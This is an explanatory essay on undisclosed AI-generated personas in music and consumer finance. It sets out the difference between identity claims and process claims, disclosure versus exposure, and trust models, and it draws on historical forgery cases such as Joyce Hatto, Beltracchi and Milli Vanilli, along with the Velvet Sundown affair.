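# Undisclosed AI personas in music and financial customer service: disclosure, provenance and trust

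## AI personas, disclosure and trust: the basic ideas

An AI persona is an AI-generated identity that appears to belong to a real person. It usually has a name and a face, and often a voice and a life story. Some producers release songs under such identities, and some lenders and banks use them to talk to customers. The dispute is mostly about whether selling music or financial services through an AI persona without telling the buyer erodes trust, and how much disclosure rules and records of origin can help.

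The Velvet Sundown, an AI band presented as human, is a typical case in music. Mouriquand, in *The Velvet Sundown explained*, lists its singer, guitarist, bassist and percussionist by name, and none of the four exists. The equivalent in finance is a calling agent. Suppose a lender uses software to call borrowers whose payments are late, names it Anna and gives it a natural-sounding woman's voice. A borrower who answers will assume that Anna works at the lender. Banks do something similar in text chat, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, noted that their chatbots "sometimes have human names". But a human name alone doesn't make a persona. Bank of America calls its chatbot Erica, and a customer who knows that Erica is a chatbot isn't misled.

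The streaming service Spotify, which introduced a badge for AI personas in 2026, uses a narrower definition. Its *AI Persona Badging* help page reserves the term for artists with a photorealistic AI-generated visual identity that could make a listener think the artist is a real person. That leaves out a singer with a synthetic voice, a made-up biography and a logo in place of a portrait. The broader sense is more useful in finance, since a caller sees no picture.

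Impersonation of real artists is a related problem. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Luke Temple of the band Here We Go Magic learned from Instagram messages that the group had apparently released a new track. Someone had put an AI-generated song on Spotify, Tidal and YouTube under the band's name. Because the name belonged to real musicians, they could recognise the fraud and object to it. An invented singer has no such victim, so any complaint has to come from listeners, rival musicians or the press.

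### Identity claims and process claims

An identity claim is a statement or implication about who is singing or speaking. A process claim is a statement or implication about how someone made a song, an image or a message. Either can be true while the other is false.

If a singer with a real name and career records over an AI backing track, the identity claim is true. The process claim is true if the credits mention AI and false if they list a drummer who never played.

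Xania Monet is the reverse case, an R&B singer who does not exist but whose lyrics are written by a human, the poet Telisha Jones. Suno, a service that generates whole songs, supplies the vocals and instruments. According to *AI Artists in the Music Industry*, the project won a $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media in September 2025. MusicRadar's *Xania is an extension of me* recounts a television interview in which Jones maintained that the lyrics came "100%" from her. When she mentioned that Xania gets fan letters, the interviewer objected that the people writing them think Xania is real. Jones's defence, that there is a real person behind Xania, is true as a claim about process, since she wrote the words, but the objection was about identity.

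The two kinds of claim are hardest to separate for the lead vocal. *Josh Fawaz's Suno Workflow Reignites Debate Over AI in Hitmaking* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a chart-topping producer who posted a video of his method. Fawaz sings badly on purpose, feeds the recording into Suno and gets back a polished vocal. He is a real person and has been open about the process, but there is no simple answer to who is singing on the record.

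Labels that describe how a track was made can fail to show whether the artist is a real person. In *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026), the global record-industry body IFPI and seven other organisations announced two voluntary labels for tracks. The text that the Italian federation FIMI published under the same title defines them. "AI-Generated" applies where AI produced all or the primary portion of the creative elements, for example the lead vocal or a key instrumental performance. "AI-Assisted" applies where humans performed the lead vocal and primary instruments and AI supplied some other expressive element. A song with a real singer over an AI backing track could therefore get the same label as a fully prompted song by an invented singer, if the backing counts as a key performance. A human band that hid behind AI-generated faces would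 get no label, because the scheme does not yet apply to cover art or videos. Spotify handles identity and process separately, with a badge that concerns an artist's public identity and a feature called AI Credits that covers how the artist made the music.

### Openly fictional performers

Invented performers are much older than generative AI, and many of them deceive nobody. The musician Damon Albarn and the comic artist Jamie Hewlett formed Gorillaz in 1998 as a band of four cartoon characters: 2-D, Murdoc Niccals, Noodle and Russel Hobbs. The characters have a fictional home and appear in comic strips and interviews. On the first tour, the human musicians played out of sight behind a giant screen. But Albarn and Hewlett talked to the press about the project under their own names and described it as a comment on manufactured pop, so fans could know that the characters were fictional.

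Hatsune Miku comes closer to an AI persona, because the voice is synthetic. The Japanese company Crypton Future Media released Miku in 2007 as software that sings lyrics and melodies entered by users, in a voice derived from the voice actress Saki Fujita. The company's *Who is Hatsune Miku?* page lists an age (16), a height (158 cm) and a favourite tempo, but it opens by calling Miku "a singing voice synthesizer". Nederlander Concerts' *Hatsune Miku* page also tells ticket buyers that Miku is music software.

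Both acts have a name, a face, a voice and a biography, which is everything an AI persona has, yet their audiences hold no false beliefs about them. This seems to be because the characters are drawn, so they look fictional at first sight, and because their makers are open about who does what. Spotify's photorealism test covers only the first reason. That seems reasonable for a badge that a reviewer has to apply by looking at a profile, but it means that a photorealistic singer gets the badge however open the maker has been.

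### Disclosed, unnoticed, exposed

Disclosure means telling the audience that a persona or a piece of content is AI-generated. Exposure is the discovery, through someone other than the seller, that an undisclosed persona is AI. Together they give three situations in which a buyer can meet a persona:

- **Disclosed:** the buyer knows.
- **Undisclosed and unnoticed:** the buyer takes the persona for a person.
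- **Undisclosed and then exposed:** the buyer took the persona for a person and has since found out.

The situation depends on the buyer as well as the persona. Jones was explaining Xania Monet on national television while fans were writing to Xania. A persona can also move from one situation to another. Breaking Rust, an AI country act, reached No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart with "Walk My Walk". Many listeners learned that AI had made the song only when the press covered it, according to PYMNTS's *The Chart-Topping Country Hit Made Entirely by AI*. At least some of the buyers behind that chart position therefore probably didn't know, and their purchases don't show what they would have done if the song had been labelled as AI-made.

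People often use evidence from one situation to argue about another, where it usually doesn't apply. An experiment that labels a song as AI-made and asks for ratings measures the disclosure penalty, the fall in trust, liking or sales that disclosure itself causes. It can't show how people react to deception, because the experimenter told them the truth. Sales by an undetected AI persona show that the persona passes for human and that people like the product, but not whether they would be angry or indifferent if they found out.

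When an undisclosed AI persona is exposed, people learn both that the singer or caller is AI and that the seller hid it. Any drop in trust afterwards combines their reactions to the two facts. To separate them, a researcher needs a comparison group that knew from the start. Real cases of exposure are also a skewed sample, because reporters look into acts that have become popular, and a persona that nobody ever catches leaves no case to study. Spotify reports that listeners dislike finding out that a human-seeming profile is AI-generated, but the company gives no figures, and its report covers only listeners who did find out.

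Whether sellers disclose also depends on how the disclosure penalty compares with the losses from exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that a seller would lose 10 sales in every 100 by disclosing and 50 if exposed. The seller then does better on average by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below one in five. This calculation leaves out spillover, the loss of trust that spreads from an exposed fake to honest sellers in the same market. Those losses fall on other sellers, so a seller who looks only at their own revenue will ignore them. Most of the case for disclosure rules depends on spillover, and is only as strong as the evidence that spillover happens.

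### What buyers trust a persona for

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The truster expects that party to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The other party must be identifiable, and the truster must perceive it as acting with a will of its own, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the rain in this sense.

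The word "perceive" matters for personas because people can trust a singer or a caller who does not exist, as long as they believe that person is real. When they stop believing this, they no longer have that person to trust, and they presumably judge whoever was behind the persona instead, such as the producer, the record label or the lender.

Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three perceived qualities. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster accepts, and it depends partly on whether someone's actions match their words. A buyer who learns through disclosure that a singer or caller is an AI might think less of its ability or the goodwill behind it. A buyer who learns through exposure also sees a mismatch between the seller's words and actions, which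 bears directly on the seller's integrity.

Buyers stand to lose different things in the two markets. Listeners can hear whether a song is any good, so the persona adds little information about quality. It does offer the sense that a person wrote the song and perhaps lived what it describes. Listeners lose that when they learn the persona is AI, even though the song itself has not changed.

A bank customer can't judge the service by listening to it. A human name and voice suggest someone who understands the product, who could be named in a complaint, and whose promises are binding. If Anna agrees to waive a late fee, the borrower assumes that she had the authority to do so. The CFPB warned that chatbots may give inaccurate information, which can lead customers into the wrong product or into penalty charges, and that they may fail to recognise when a customer is invoking rights under federal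 law. The financial institution is responsible for meeting those legal duties whatever name its chatbot has, but customers may check less when the name sounds human.

Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster has evidence of goodwill. A cold call from a lender comes at that early stage. However, their model describes trust inside organisations, and they cautioned that its propositions may not hold elsewhere, so applying it to lenders, and even more so to singers, is an extrapolation.

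### Four measures that people call trust

**Stated trust** is the trust people report in a survey. Mayer and colleagues thought that measuring trust required a survey or something like it, because willingness to be vulnerable is a state of mind that may not show in behaviour. They also insisted on asking "trust them to do what?" For example, someone may trust a bank's assistant to report a balance but not to recommend a mortgage.

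**Liking** is how much people enjoy a song or a conversation. Music experiments often measure it, but it is not trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense because it involves no vulnerability. A listener can enjoy a record while believing its maker is dishonest.

**Purchases and repayment** are behaviour. In the model, people take a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, so an action that risks little reveals little trust. Playing a song on a subscription that the listener already pays for risks a few minutes, while taking out a loan over the phone risks much more. Repayment is harder to interpret because, as Mayer and colleagues pointed out, control mechanisms or a lack of alternatives may lead people to cooperate even without trust. A borrower who pays after a call from Anna may only be protecting a credit record.

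Spillover would appear as a fall in **confidence in a whole market**, which the model does not cover because it describes one party's trust in another specific party. A fall in trust towards an exposed band does not imply a fall in trust towards bands in general, so to detect spillover researchers have to ask about sellers who did nothing wrong. Anecdotally, the writer of Saving Country Music, an American music site, reports that listeners already attack human artists for using AI on the basis of guesswork. One of these artists is Jesse Lovelock, who deliberately keeps almost no online presence. A commenter on the site described a Reddit thread where the general consensus was that Lovelock's album was AI. The site's writer has spoken to Lovelock and vouches for his existence. This looks like spillover, but nobody has shown that exposed fakes caused the suspicion, and general awareness of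 AI music might be enough to explain it.

### Tracing where a work came from

Provenance is the record of where a work or file came from and what people have done to it since. Authentication means checking a claimed origin using records, expert judgement or technical tests. Both terms come from the art and antiques trade and now apply to audio files.

Platforms and regulators have two ways to learn that something is AI-generated. Self-declaration depends on the maker or seller reporting it, and fails when sellers have a reason to lie. Detection infers AI origin from the content, but it can miss AI-generated content or wrongly flag real musicians' work.

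Two technical systems carry declarations from makers to audiences. DDEX AI credits are fields in the data that the music industry sends to streaming services with each track, and they record which parts of the track used AI. Even fully accurate credits would not show whether the singer exists, because they describe only how the track was made. Content Credentials, also known as C2PA, are an open standard for attaching a signed, tamper-evident record of origin to a media file. The signature lets a reader check that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but not that the record was true in the first place.

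## Forged performances and paintings before AI: Joyce Hatto, Beltracchi and Drewe

False claims backed by genuine-looking records are an old problem in the sale of music and paintings. The older cases are useful because, in most of them, experts praised the work, someone discovered the deception, and critics, buyers and courts then had years to react. Nearly all of these deceptions went unnoticed until somebody exposed them, so the cases are good evidence about exposure but poor evidence about honest labelling.

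### The Joyce Hatto recordings

Joyce Hatto was an English pianist who had a modest concert career and stopped performing in public in the 1970s. In her seventies she seemed to become one of the most prolific recording artists in the world. Her husband, William Barrington-Coupe, ran a small label called Concert Artist and released many discs under her name, most after 2003. Cook and Sapp, in *Purely coincidental?*, found 104 CDs on one retailer's website, with music from Scarlatti to Messiaen. Hatto had cancer for much of this time, which made the output more remarkable. A Boston Globe critic called her "the greatest living pianist that almost no one has ever heard of". She died in June 2006, aged 77.

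Some listeners doubted Hatto's recordings long before anyone could prove they were fraudulent. In March 2006 the British magazine Gramophone ran an article about her by the critic Jeremy Nicholas, and readers wrote in to ask whether she was really ill and whether the recordings were hers. Nicholas challenged them to produce evidence that would stand up in court, and nobody did. In January 2007 a member of an online newsgroup wrote, correctly, that the same pianist could not have played both the Mozart sonatas and the Prokofiev. One person told the writer to get new ears, and others replied that many pianists play differently depending on the repertoire.

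The proof came a few weeks later from software. Hebblethwaite's *Junk Shop Classical On Joyce Hatto* describes how Brian Ventura, who worked on Wall Street, copied Hatto's disc of Liszt's *Transcendental Studies* onto his iPod. iTunes identified the pianist as László Simon, who had recorded the studies for the Swedish label BIS. According to Techdirt's *iTunes Exposes Classical Music Hoax*, iTunes recognised albums by comparing their track lengths, not their sound, with a database. Ventura compared the disc with samples of Simon's on Amazon and wrote to Jed Distler, a Gramophone reviewer. Distler tried other Hatto discs and found more mismatches, including a disc of Rachmaninov concertos that came up as Yefim Bronfman's.

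Gramophone then asked Andrew Rose of Pristine Audio to compare the waveforms. Smith (2007) reported the results in *Masterpieces Or Fakes?*. Ten of the twelve Liszt tracks were identical to Simon's, and an eleventh came from a 1993 disc called *Nojima Plays Liszt*. A track from Leopold Godowsky's studies on Chopin sounded odd, and Rose found that someone had stretched its duration by 15.112 per cent. When he reversed the stretch, it matched a recording by Carlo Grante. iTunes had not flagged this disc. *Purely Coincidental?* (2007), a companion page to Cook and Sapp's article, explains that it was still a good candidate for a search by hand because the studies are so difficult that only a handful of pianists had recorded the whole set.

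Cook and Sapp, who worked at a research centre that studied recordings of Chopin's mazurkas, had meanwhile reached the same conclusion about another release by comparing timing. They measured the length of every beat in each performance and calculated how closely the timing of one recording followed that of another, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For the Mazurka Op. 68 No. 3, Hatto's recording and one by Eugen Indjic scored 0.996. Two reissues of a single 1948 recording by Jerzy Śmidowicz scored 0.993, so the Hatto and Indjic recordings were as alike as two copies of the same performance. Arthur Rubinstein's 1939 and 1966 recordings of the piece scored only 0.773 against each other. The Hatto track ran 2.8% slower than Indjic's, but the match was still detectable because a uniform change of speed doesn't alter the proportions between the beats.

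Each of these checks needed a published original to compare against. A newly generated song has no original, so automatic detection of AI music has to look for traces of the generator in the sound.

Barrington-Coupe at first denied everything. On 26 February 2007, eleven days after the first report, Gramophone published the substance of a letter he had sent to Robert von Bahr, the head of BIS. *'I did it for my wife'* (Smith, 2007) reports that he admitted in the letter to passing off other pianists' recordings as his wife's. He wrote that her grunts of pain had spoiled one session after another, that he had begun covering them with short passages from pianists who played like her, and that the passages had grown longer. He also maintained that she knew nothing about it. Hebblethwaite doesn't believe this, because the discs credited Hatto with concertos she had never played with any orchestra.

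René Köhler, the conductor credited on those concertos, is the closest parallel in the case to an AI persona. Hatto was a real pianist with a false discography, but Köhler never existed. Barrington-Coupe supplied a biography in which Köhler was a Polish-German Jew who had survived the Warsaw Ghetto and deportation to Treblinka. Peter Lemken, a German conservatory graduate, disputed this online in 2005, to little effect. In WNYC Studios' *Performance Artist*, the journalist Mark Singer suggested that this was partly because nobody wanted to challenge a Holocaust survivor. Hatto's cancer also discouraged challenges. A persona's life story can therefore make questions about the persona seem cruel, as well as making the music more appealing.

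### What the critics did with their praise

Several critics had reviewed the same performance under two names without knowing it. In 1992 Bryce Morrison wrote in Gramophone that Bronfman's recording of Rachmaninov's Third Concerto lacked "angst or urgency" and that Bronfman sounded "oddly unmoved". In 2007 Morrison reviewed the same recording, now credited to Hatto, and found it "stunning" and "truly great". His taste may have changed a little in the fifteen years between the reviews, but Hatto's name and life story are the obvious explanation.

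After the fraud was exposed, most critics kept their opinion of the playing but credited it to other pianists. The philosopher Denis Dutton had been moved by a Schubert recording credited to Hatto on the radio. In *Shoot the Piano Player*, Dutton (2007) argued that the deceived reviewers' opinions were still reasonable because the copied pianists played beautifully, and he promised to buy the real pianist's disc once it was identified. MusicWeb International left its glowing review of the Rachmaninov disc online, under a notice saying that the disc had been withdrawn from sale and suggesting that Bronfman was the pianist. Hebblethwaite reports that sales rose for all the pianists whose work Barrington-Coupe had taken.

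Some of the praise could not be transferred to the pianists who had actually played, because it was for Hatto's story. In a Gramophone review of the Liszt and Godowsky discs, Morrison had invited readers to celebrate a "triumph of mind over matter" that had not taken place. Hatto's genuine work suffered too, including the recording of Arnold Bax's *Symphonic Variations* that she made with the conductor Vernon Handley in 1970. In 2006 Handley called her "absolutely marvellous" as a soloist. After the exposure he said that she had "a very doubtful sense of rhythm" and that the Bax recording had been "a tremendous labour". He may simply have been polite in 2006, but the fakes seem to have lowered his opinion of that recording.

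### Three accounts of what is wrong with a forgery

Philosophers had been arguing about such cases for decades, mostly using the example of Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who forged Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s. When a Rotterdam museum unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* in 1937, the leading authority Abraham Bredius called it "every inch a Vermeer". Van Meegeren confessed only in 1945, after one of his pictures turned up in Hermann Göring's collection and the Dutch authorities arrested him on suspicion of selling a national treasure to the enemy. The painting looked the same after the confession, so it is not obvious why anyone should have thought less of it.

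Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that the fault in a forgery is its false claim to originality, not how it looks. A picture that was beautiful when attributed to Vermeer is still beautiful after it is identified as a van Meegeren. Originality in Lessing's sense depends on when a work was made. Vermeer found new ways to paint light and stillness in the seventeenth century, while van Meegeren repeated them nearly three hundred years later and presented the results as Vermeer's original work.

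This fits the critics who still admired the "Hatto" recordings once they knew the playing was Simon's or Bronfman's. But Lessing also held that forgery is possible only in creative arts such as painting and composition, not in the performing arts, which is hard to reconcile with the Hatto discs. Dutton made a more general objection in *Artistic Crimes* (1979). If a musician announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed and practised beforehand, the music is his own, but he has misled the audience about what he is doing. False originality therefore can't be all that is wrong with forgery.

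Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), thought that a forgery could differ aesthetically from the original even for a viewer who can't tell them apart. Someone who knows that one of two pictures is the Vermeer knows there may be a difference they could learn to see, so they look at the pictures differently, as practice for seeing it. The van Meegeren affair partly supports this view. Dutton noted that each accepted fake helped to validate the next, so the forger's own mannerisms crept into what experts took to be Vermeer's style, and that it is now hard to see how the later fakes fooled anyone.

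Critics of Goodman accept that knowledge can sharpen the eye but doubt that this makes an original and a forgery aesthetically different. The encyclopedia entry *Art, Authenticity in* objects that Goodman confuses an aesthetic difference with a difference that is merely relevant to aesthetics. The chance that a viewer will one day spot a different brushstroke does not make the pictures aesthetically different now. The Hatto case raises another problem. Morrison heard urgency under one name and none under the other, but both discs held the same performance, so a false belief had changed what he heard and he could not have been learning to hear a real difference.

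Goodman also explained why forgery seems to belong to painting more than to music. As Shusterman summarises in *Goodman on the Work of Art*, painting is what Goodman called an autographic art, in which even an exact duplicate is not authentic, because authenticity depends on how the object came to exist. Music is allographic, meaning that any performance that follows the score is a genuine instance of the piece. On this view, nobody can forge Liszt's *Transcendental Studies*, though somebody can write a new piece and claim that Liszt wrote it. Philosophers still disagree about whether existing works of music and literature can be forged. Peter Lamarque holds that any attempt to do so only produces another copy of the work, while *Literary Indiscernibles, Referential Forgery, and the Possibility of Allographic Art* argues against him.

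Goodman conceded in a footnote that someone could forge a performance by passing it off as a particular musician's, but he set this aside because he was interested in works. This kind of forgery is the main issue for record buyers, who are usually paying for a particular performance and care about its history much as art buyers care about a painting's.

Dutton's own account in *Artistic Crimes* starts from performance. A listener admires a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Studies* for its speed and accuracy, until a friend explains that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Dutton argued that the listener is right to be disappointed, because part of the achievement in playing Liszt is producing the notes with ten fingers, and listeners expect that. In this sense, every work of art is something a person did within certain limits and against certain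 difficulties. A forgery is wrong because it misrepresents what was achieved, whether through a false signature or in some other way.

Hatto fits this account better than the other two. The recordings misrepresented the achievement of a sick woman in her seventies, while Simon and Indjic got no credit for what they had really achieved. Dutton did not call Hatto a forger, however. A forger passes off his own work as somebody else's, whereas the Hatto discs passed off other people's work as hers. That is plagiarism, which also misrepresents an achievement.

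Dutton's account is weakest where it relies on listeners' expectations, because these change. He accepted that electronically produced speed might one day become normal in piano recordings, and that listeners would then praise the engineers. If so, a recording that counts as fraud in one decade could be ordinary studio work in another, and a producer who uses AI vocals can reply that pop listeners stopped expecting an untouched voice years ago. Dutton could answer that most listeners still have particular expectations at any given time, and that a seller who exploits a mistaken one is deceiving them. That seems right, but whether the seller has done wrong then depends on evidence about what audiences expect. Dutton also doubted that informed listeners ever respond to music without thinking of the person behind it, which is harder to believe of people who play it in the background.

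### When nobody is copied

An AI persona need not copy any existing artist, and its named author does not exist. Lessing's account hardly applies here, because a song released this year under an invented name is not misdated, and the tune may well be new. Goodman compares two pictures, but here there is no second work to compare, although a listener who knows that a track is AI-generated might learn to hear what such tracks have in common.

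Dutton's account does apply to generated vocals, because a listener who takes one for a singer's will admire breath control and phrasing that nobody performed. But that is a mistake about process, and Dutton did not think that a wrong name always matters. He wrote that some stanzas by Keats would need no great reappraisal if Shelley turned out to have written them. If a human songwriter and a human session singer made a record and released it behind an AI-generated face, Dutton would have no complaint, because the achievement would be as described. Yet fans who wrote letters to that face, as Xania Monet's fans did, would still be mistaken about who would read them.

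The nearest older case is probably the Austrian violinist Fritz Kreisler. For about thirty years he performed and published short pieces as his arrangements of works by minor composers such as Gaetano Pugnani and François Francoeur. In 1935 Olin Downes, the music critic of the New York Times, asked him where the original of one of the Pugnani pieces was, and Kreisler admitted that he had written it himself, along with many of the others. Unlike Köhler, his composers were real people, but they were so obscure that their names worked almost like invented ones. Kreisler explained that he had needed short pieces for his recitals and had thought it tactless to fill a programme with his own name. Ernest Newman, the critic of the Sunday Times in London, attacked him in print for the deception. Kreisler replied that changing the name had not changed the value of the pieces.

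Most musicians sided with Kreisler, and violinists still play the pieces, now under his name. Three things made him easier to forgive. He admitted the truth when Downes asked, which was closer to late disclosure than to exposure. Audiences already admired him. And the truth raised their opinion of him, because the famous player was also a skilful composer. When a band turns out to be AI-generated, the truth will usually lower listeners' opinion of the human achievement behind the music. If Dutton is right, people's disappointment should depend on whether the truth raises or lowers their opinion of that achievement, although a single well-loved violinist is thin evidence for this.

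Barrington-Coupe had used entirely invented performers decades before the Hatto discs. Hebblethwaite found that early in Barrington-Coupe's career, he repackaged recordings he had no rights to under made-up names, including the conductors Homer Lott and Wilhelm Havagesse. Lott had no life story and no admirers, and the records caused no scandal on the scale of the Hatto affair. In 2017 collectors could still buy them for between £1.50 and £8.99.

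### How experts authenticate a painting

Art experts establish a painting's origin by checking ownership records, examining the work by eye and running laboratory tests. *In Art We Trust* (Li, Ma and Renneboog, 2021) sorts the provenance notes in auction catalogues into four kinds: pedigree (the chain of past owners, ideally back to the artist), exhibitions, mentions in the art literature, and certificates from the artist, the family or an expert. The most important publication in the art literature is the catalogue raisonné, which lists all of an artist's known works.

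Experts can see what records miss, but they judge a work against others they already accept as genuine, and van Meegeren's success shows how a few accepted fakes can corrupt that standard. Laboratory tests do not have that weakness. Chemists tested the lead white paint in van Meegeren's *Emmaus* by comparing two radioactive isotopes, lead-210 and radium-226. Smelting removes most of the radium from lead ore but leaves the lead-210, so new paint contains far more lead-210 than its radium can sustain. The excess halves about every 22 years and would have disappeared from a seventeenth-century picture, but it was still present in *Emmaus*. Such tests are much better at ruling out a work than at authenticating it, since a careful forger may have used an old canvas and old-fashioned pigments.

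The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi usually painted new works that early twentieth-century artists such as Max Ernst and Heinrich Campendonk might have made, rather than copying existing pictures. He liked to use the titles of works that old catalogues listed but that had no surviving photograph. His wife, Helene, told dealers that the pictures came from her grandfather's collection, and she dressed up as her grandmother for a photograph with some of them on the wall behind her. Werner Spies, a leading Ernst scholar, certified several of the fakes.

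In 2006 a Cologne auction house sold one of the supposed Campendonks, *Red Picture with Horses*, dated 1914, for well over €2 million. The expert and the family history had not exposed the forgery, but the buyer wanted better proof of authenticity, and a laboratory found titanium white in the paint, a pigment that artists could not yet buy in 1914. Beltracchi later explained that he had used a tube of zinc white whose label did not mention the titanium in it. Center for Art Law's *Forgery and Fraud in the Art Market as Usual* reports that a Cologne court sentenced him to six years in prison in October 2011.

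John Drewe's fraud in Britain targeted the provenance records themselves. In the 1980s the painter John Myatt advertised "genuine fakes" in the magazine Private Eye, from £150. The business was honest, and Drewe was a customer. Then Drewe told Myatt that the auction house Christie's would accept one of the pictures, in the style of the Cubist Albert Gleizes, for £25,000. The higher price came from hiding who had painted it. Myatt went on to paint about 200 works in the manner of artists such as Alberto Giacometti and Ben Nicholson, many in ordinary household paint.

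Paint like that would have failed a laboratory test, so Drewe made sure that few buyers felt they needed one. He presented himself as a wealthy scientist, donated money to the Tate's archive and gained access as a researcher there and at other London institutions. He then slipped in forged letters, sales records and altered exhibition catalogues that mentioned Myatt's pictures. A careful dealer who checked the archive would find the painting listed there. In 1999 Drewe received a six-year sentence and Myatt a one-year sentence. The police recovered only a minority of the paintings, and archivists had to treat their own records on these artists with suspicion.

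A document's presence in an archive proves only that somebody put it there. Content Credentials have the same limit, because a record can already be false when it is signed.

### What happened to prices after forgeries came to light

Li and colleagues give the best evidence on whether an exposed fake harms honest sellers. They collected every sale of a painting, watercolour or drawing in a large auction database from 2007 to 2016, about 1.8 million lots at 608 auction houses, and analysed the text of the provenance notes. After controlling for artist, size, medium, subject, year and auction house, they found that prices were 21% higher for lots with a record of past owners, 42% higher for those with an exhibition history and 54% higher for those mentioned in the literature. Trust cannot explain all of these differences, because museums tend to exhibit better pictures and scholars tend to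 write about them.

Li and colleagues tested for spillover using 54 forgery cases that turned out to be real, dating each from its first press report. They compared later prices for the forged artist's other works with prices before the report and with prices for artists whom no forgery scandal had touched. The model uses the logarithm of the price. The coefficient for an affected artist's work without provenance notes is −0.2670, which means such works sold for 23.4% less (e^−0.2670 ≈ 0.766). For works with provenance notes, the coefficient rises by 0.7054 to 0.4384, which means a price 55% higher than for comparable documented works that were not affected.

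The 23.4% loss fell on owners who, as far as anyone knows, had done nothing wrong, so it is spillover in the strict sense. The 55% gain is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest that buyers pay more for proof when they are suspicious, and that a scandal makes reliably genuine works scarcer. Trust probably doesn't explain all of a gain that large. Forgers prefer artists who are in demand, and owners with excellent papers may have chosen that moment to sell. The results were very similar when the comparison included only artists born between 1880 and 1940, but this doesn't remove either problem.

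The same paper also tests the effect of a disclosure rule. In 2012 Christie's began to require sellers to support their provenance claims with documents such as receipts, inheritance papers or old photographs. Li and colleagues compared it with Sotheby's, its closest rival. From 2013 onwards, Christie's lots with a certificate sold for 37.1% more than the average sale at Sotheby's. The test showed no significant effect when they repeated it with four false dates between 2008 and 2011, which makes it less likely that the two houses' prices were already diverging. Buyers seem to have valued documents more when sellers had to prove them.

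People in the trade disagree about how far the damage spreads. The dealer Feigen (2013), in *Why the fakes scandals at Knoedler and Beltracchi will not affect the market*, pointed to the amount of money seeking investment while interest rates were low. Knoedler was a New York gallery that closed in 2011 after 165 years, in the same month that a buyer sued it over a $17 million Jackson Pollock he said was forged. Feigen's view is compatible with the price study, because Li and colleagues measured the effect within one artist's work and did not test whether a fake Campendonk lowers prices for an unrelated painter. Nobody knows how many fakes are in circulation. Stein, in *When Imitation is Not Flattery*, cites a 2014 Swiss estimate that up to half of all works on the market are forged or misattributed, and adds that critics often call it overstated.

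Applying the result to music takes some guesswork, because an invented singer has no genuine works for people to doubt. The equivalent group would be other unknown singers in the same genre. If the pattern held, musicians with a long record of concerts, credits and collaborators would lose little or even gain, and newcomers without such a record would bear the losses. Listeners' suspicion of Jesse Lovelock, the country singer with almost no online presence, is at least consistent with this.

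### Refunds for buyers

Large auction houses will usually buy back a work that turns out to be a forgery, but record buyers rarely receive any compensation. Nobody sued Barrington-Coupe, and von Bahr told Gramophone that it would be difficult to prove any financial loss on Simon's recordings. MusicWeb International, which reviewed and sold the discs, suspended sales of everything on the label until it could establish which ones Hatto had played. This was reasonable because *Fiorentino Fakes* describes copied performances on a disc that the label had issued under the name of another pianist, Sergio Fiorentino.

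The exception is Milli Vanilli, a pop duo whose members, Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan, won the Grammy award for best new artist in February 1990. That November their producer, Frank Farian, admitted that neither of them had sung on the records. He had used session singers and hired Pilatus and Morvan for their looks. The organisers withdrew the award, and buyers across the United States sued under consumer fraud laws. In 1991 a court in Chicago approved a settlement that offered partial refunds to anyone who had bought a recording or a concert ticket, an estimated ten million people. The refunds were a few dollars at most, and buyers could keep their records.

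The voices on those records were human and the songs had not changed, so the buyers' only complaint was that they had paid for one pair of singers and got others. That makes the case a closer precedent for AI personas than any of the forged paintings. But it depended on one record company with money and millions of people who had each bought something. A listener who hears an AI persona through a monthly streaming subscription pays no separate price for the song, so even a court that accepted the same argument would struggle to work out what to refund.

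## The Velvet Sundown, an AI band that said it was human

The Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify in June 2025 as a four-man rock band with a 1970s sound. By early July the public knew that it was AI-generated. An impostor wrote the furious denials that the band used AI, while the band's own accounts were more evasive. Many reports at the time attributed the denials to the band and said it kept them up until it had to confess.

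### From the first album to the first suspicions

The first album, *Floating on Echoes*, came out on 5 June and the second, *Dust and Silence*, on 20 June, according to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025). The band's Spotify biography introduced the singer Gabe Farrow as a "mellotron sorcerer", alongside the guitarist Lennie West, the bassist Milo Rains and the percussionist Orion "Rio" Del Mar. These were claims about identity, but they also implied a claim about process, that the members played the music. But the credits gave only the band's name for writing, production and performance, as Stereogum's *AI-Generated Psych-Rock Band The Velvet Sundown Rack Up Hundreds Of Thousands* noted.

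Many listeners found the songs through playlists. Some heard them in Discover Weekly, which Spotify's software compiles for each user, and others in themed lists such as "Vietnam War Music". The Fader described the themed lists as Spotify's own, while Michigan Public reported that the songs were on third-party playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. Who ran the playlists matters because an uploader can own a third-party playlist or pay for a place on one, although nobody has shown that either happened here.

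Reddit users whose Discover Weekly lists had filled up with the band's songs looked for its history and found almost nothing. BGR's *An AI-Generated Rock Band Topped 500,000 Listeners On Spotify* dates the first public warnings to a couple of weeks after the band joined Spotify. The trade publication Music Ally covered the question on 26 June, and within three days the story had gone viral. An Instagram account then appeared with pictures of the four members that were recognisably AI-generated, with a yellowish, airbrushed look. Reports disagree about who ran that account, but the band's official profiles used the same pictures. The streaming service Deezer had a notice on the album *Dust and Silence* warning that some of its tracks might be AI-made.

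### The impostor's denials and the official statements

On 29 June a man who later called himself Andrew Frelon noticed that the band had almost no presence on social media. He had worked on safety for web platforms and had staged art hoaxes with AI before. His confession, which Webworm's *Rolling Stone Gets Hoaxed About a Hoax* reprints in full, describes how he renamed an old X account after the band, copied the band's pictures and had ChatGPT write an angry thread attacking journalists for not contacting "us". The thread claimed that the band never used AI, and one post ended, "Every chord, every lyric, every mistake – HUMAN". Mouriquand quoted it as the band's own words, and several other outlets also mistook the account for the band's.

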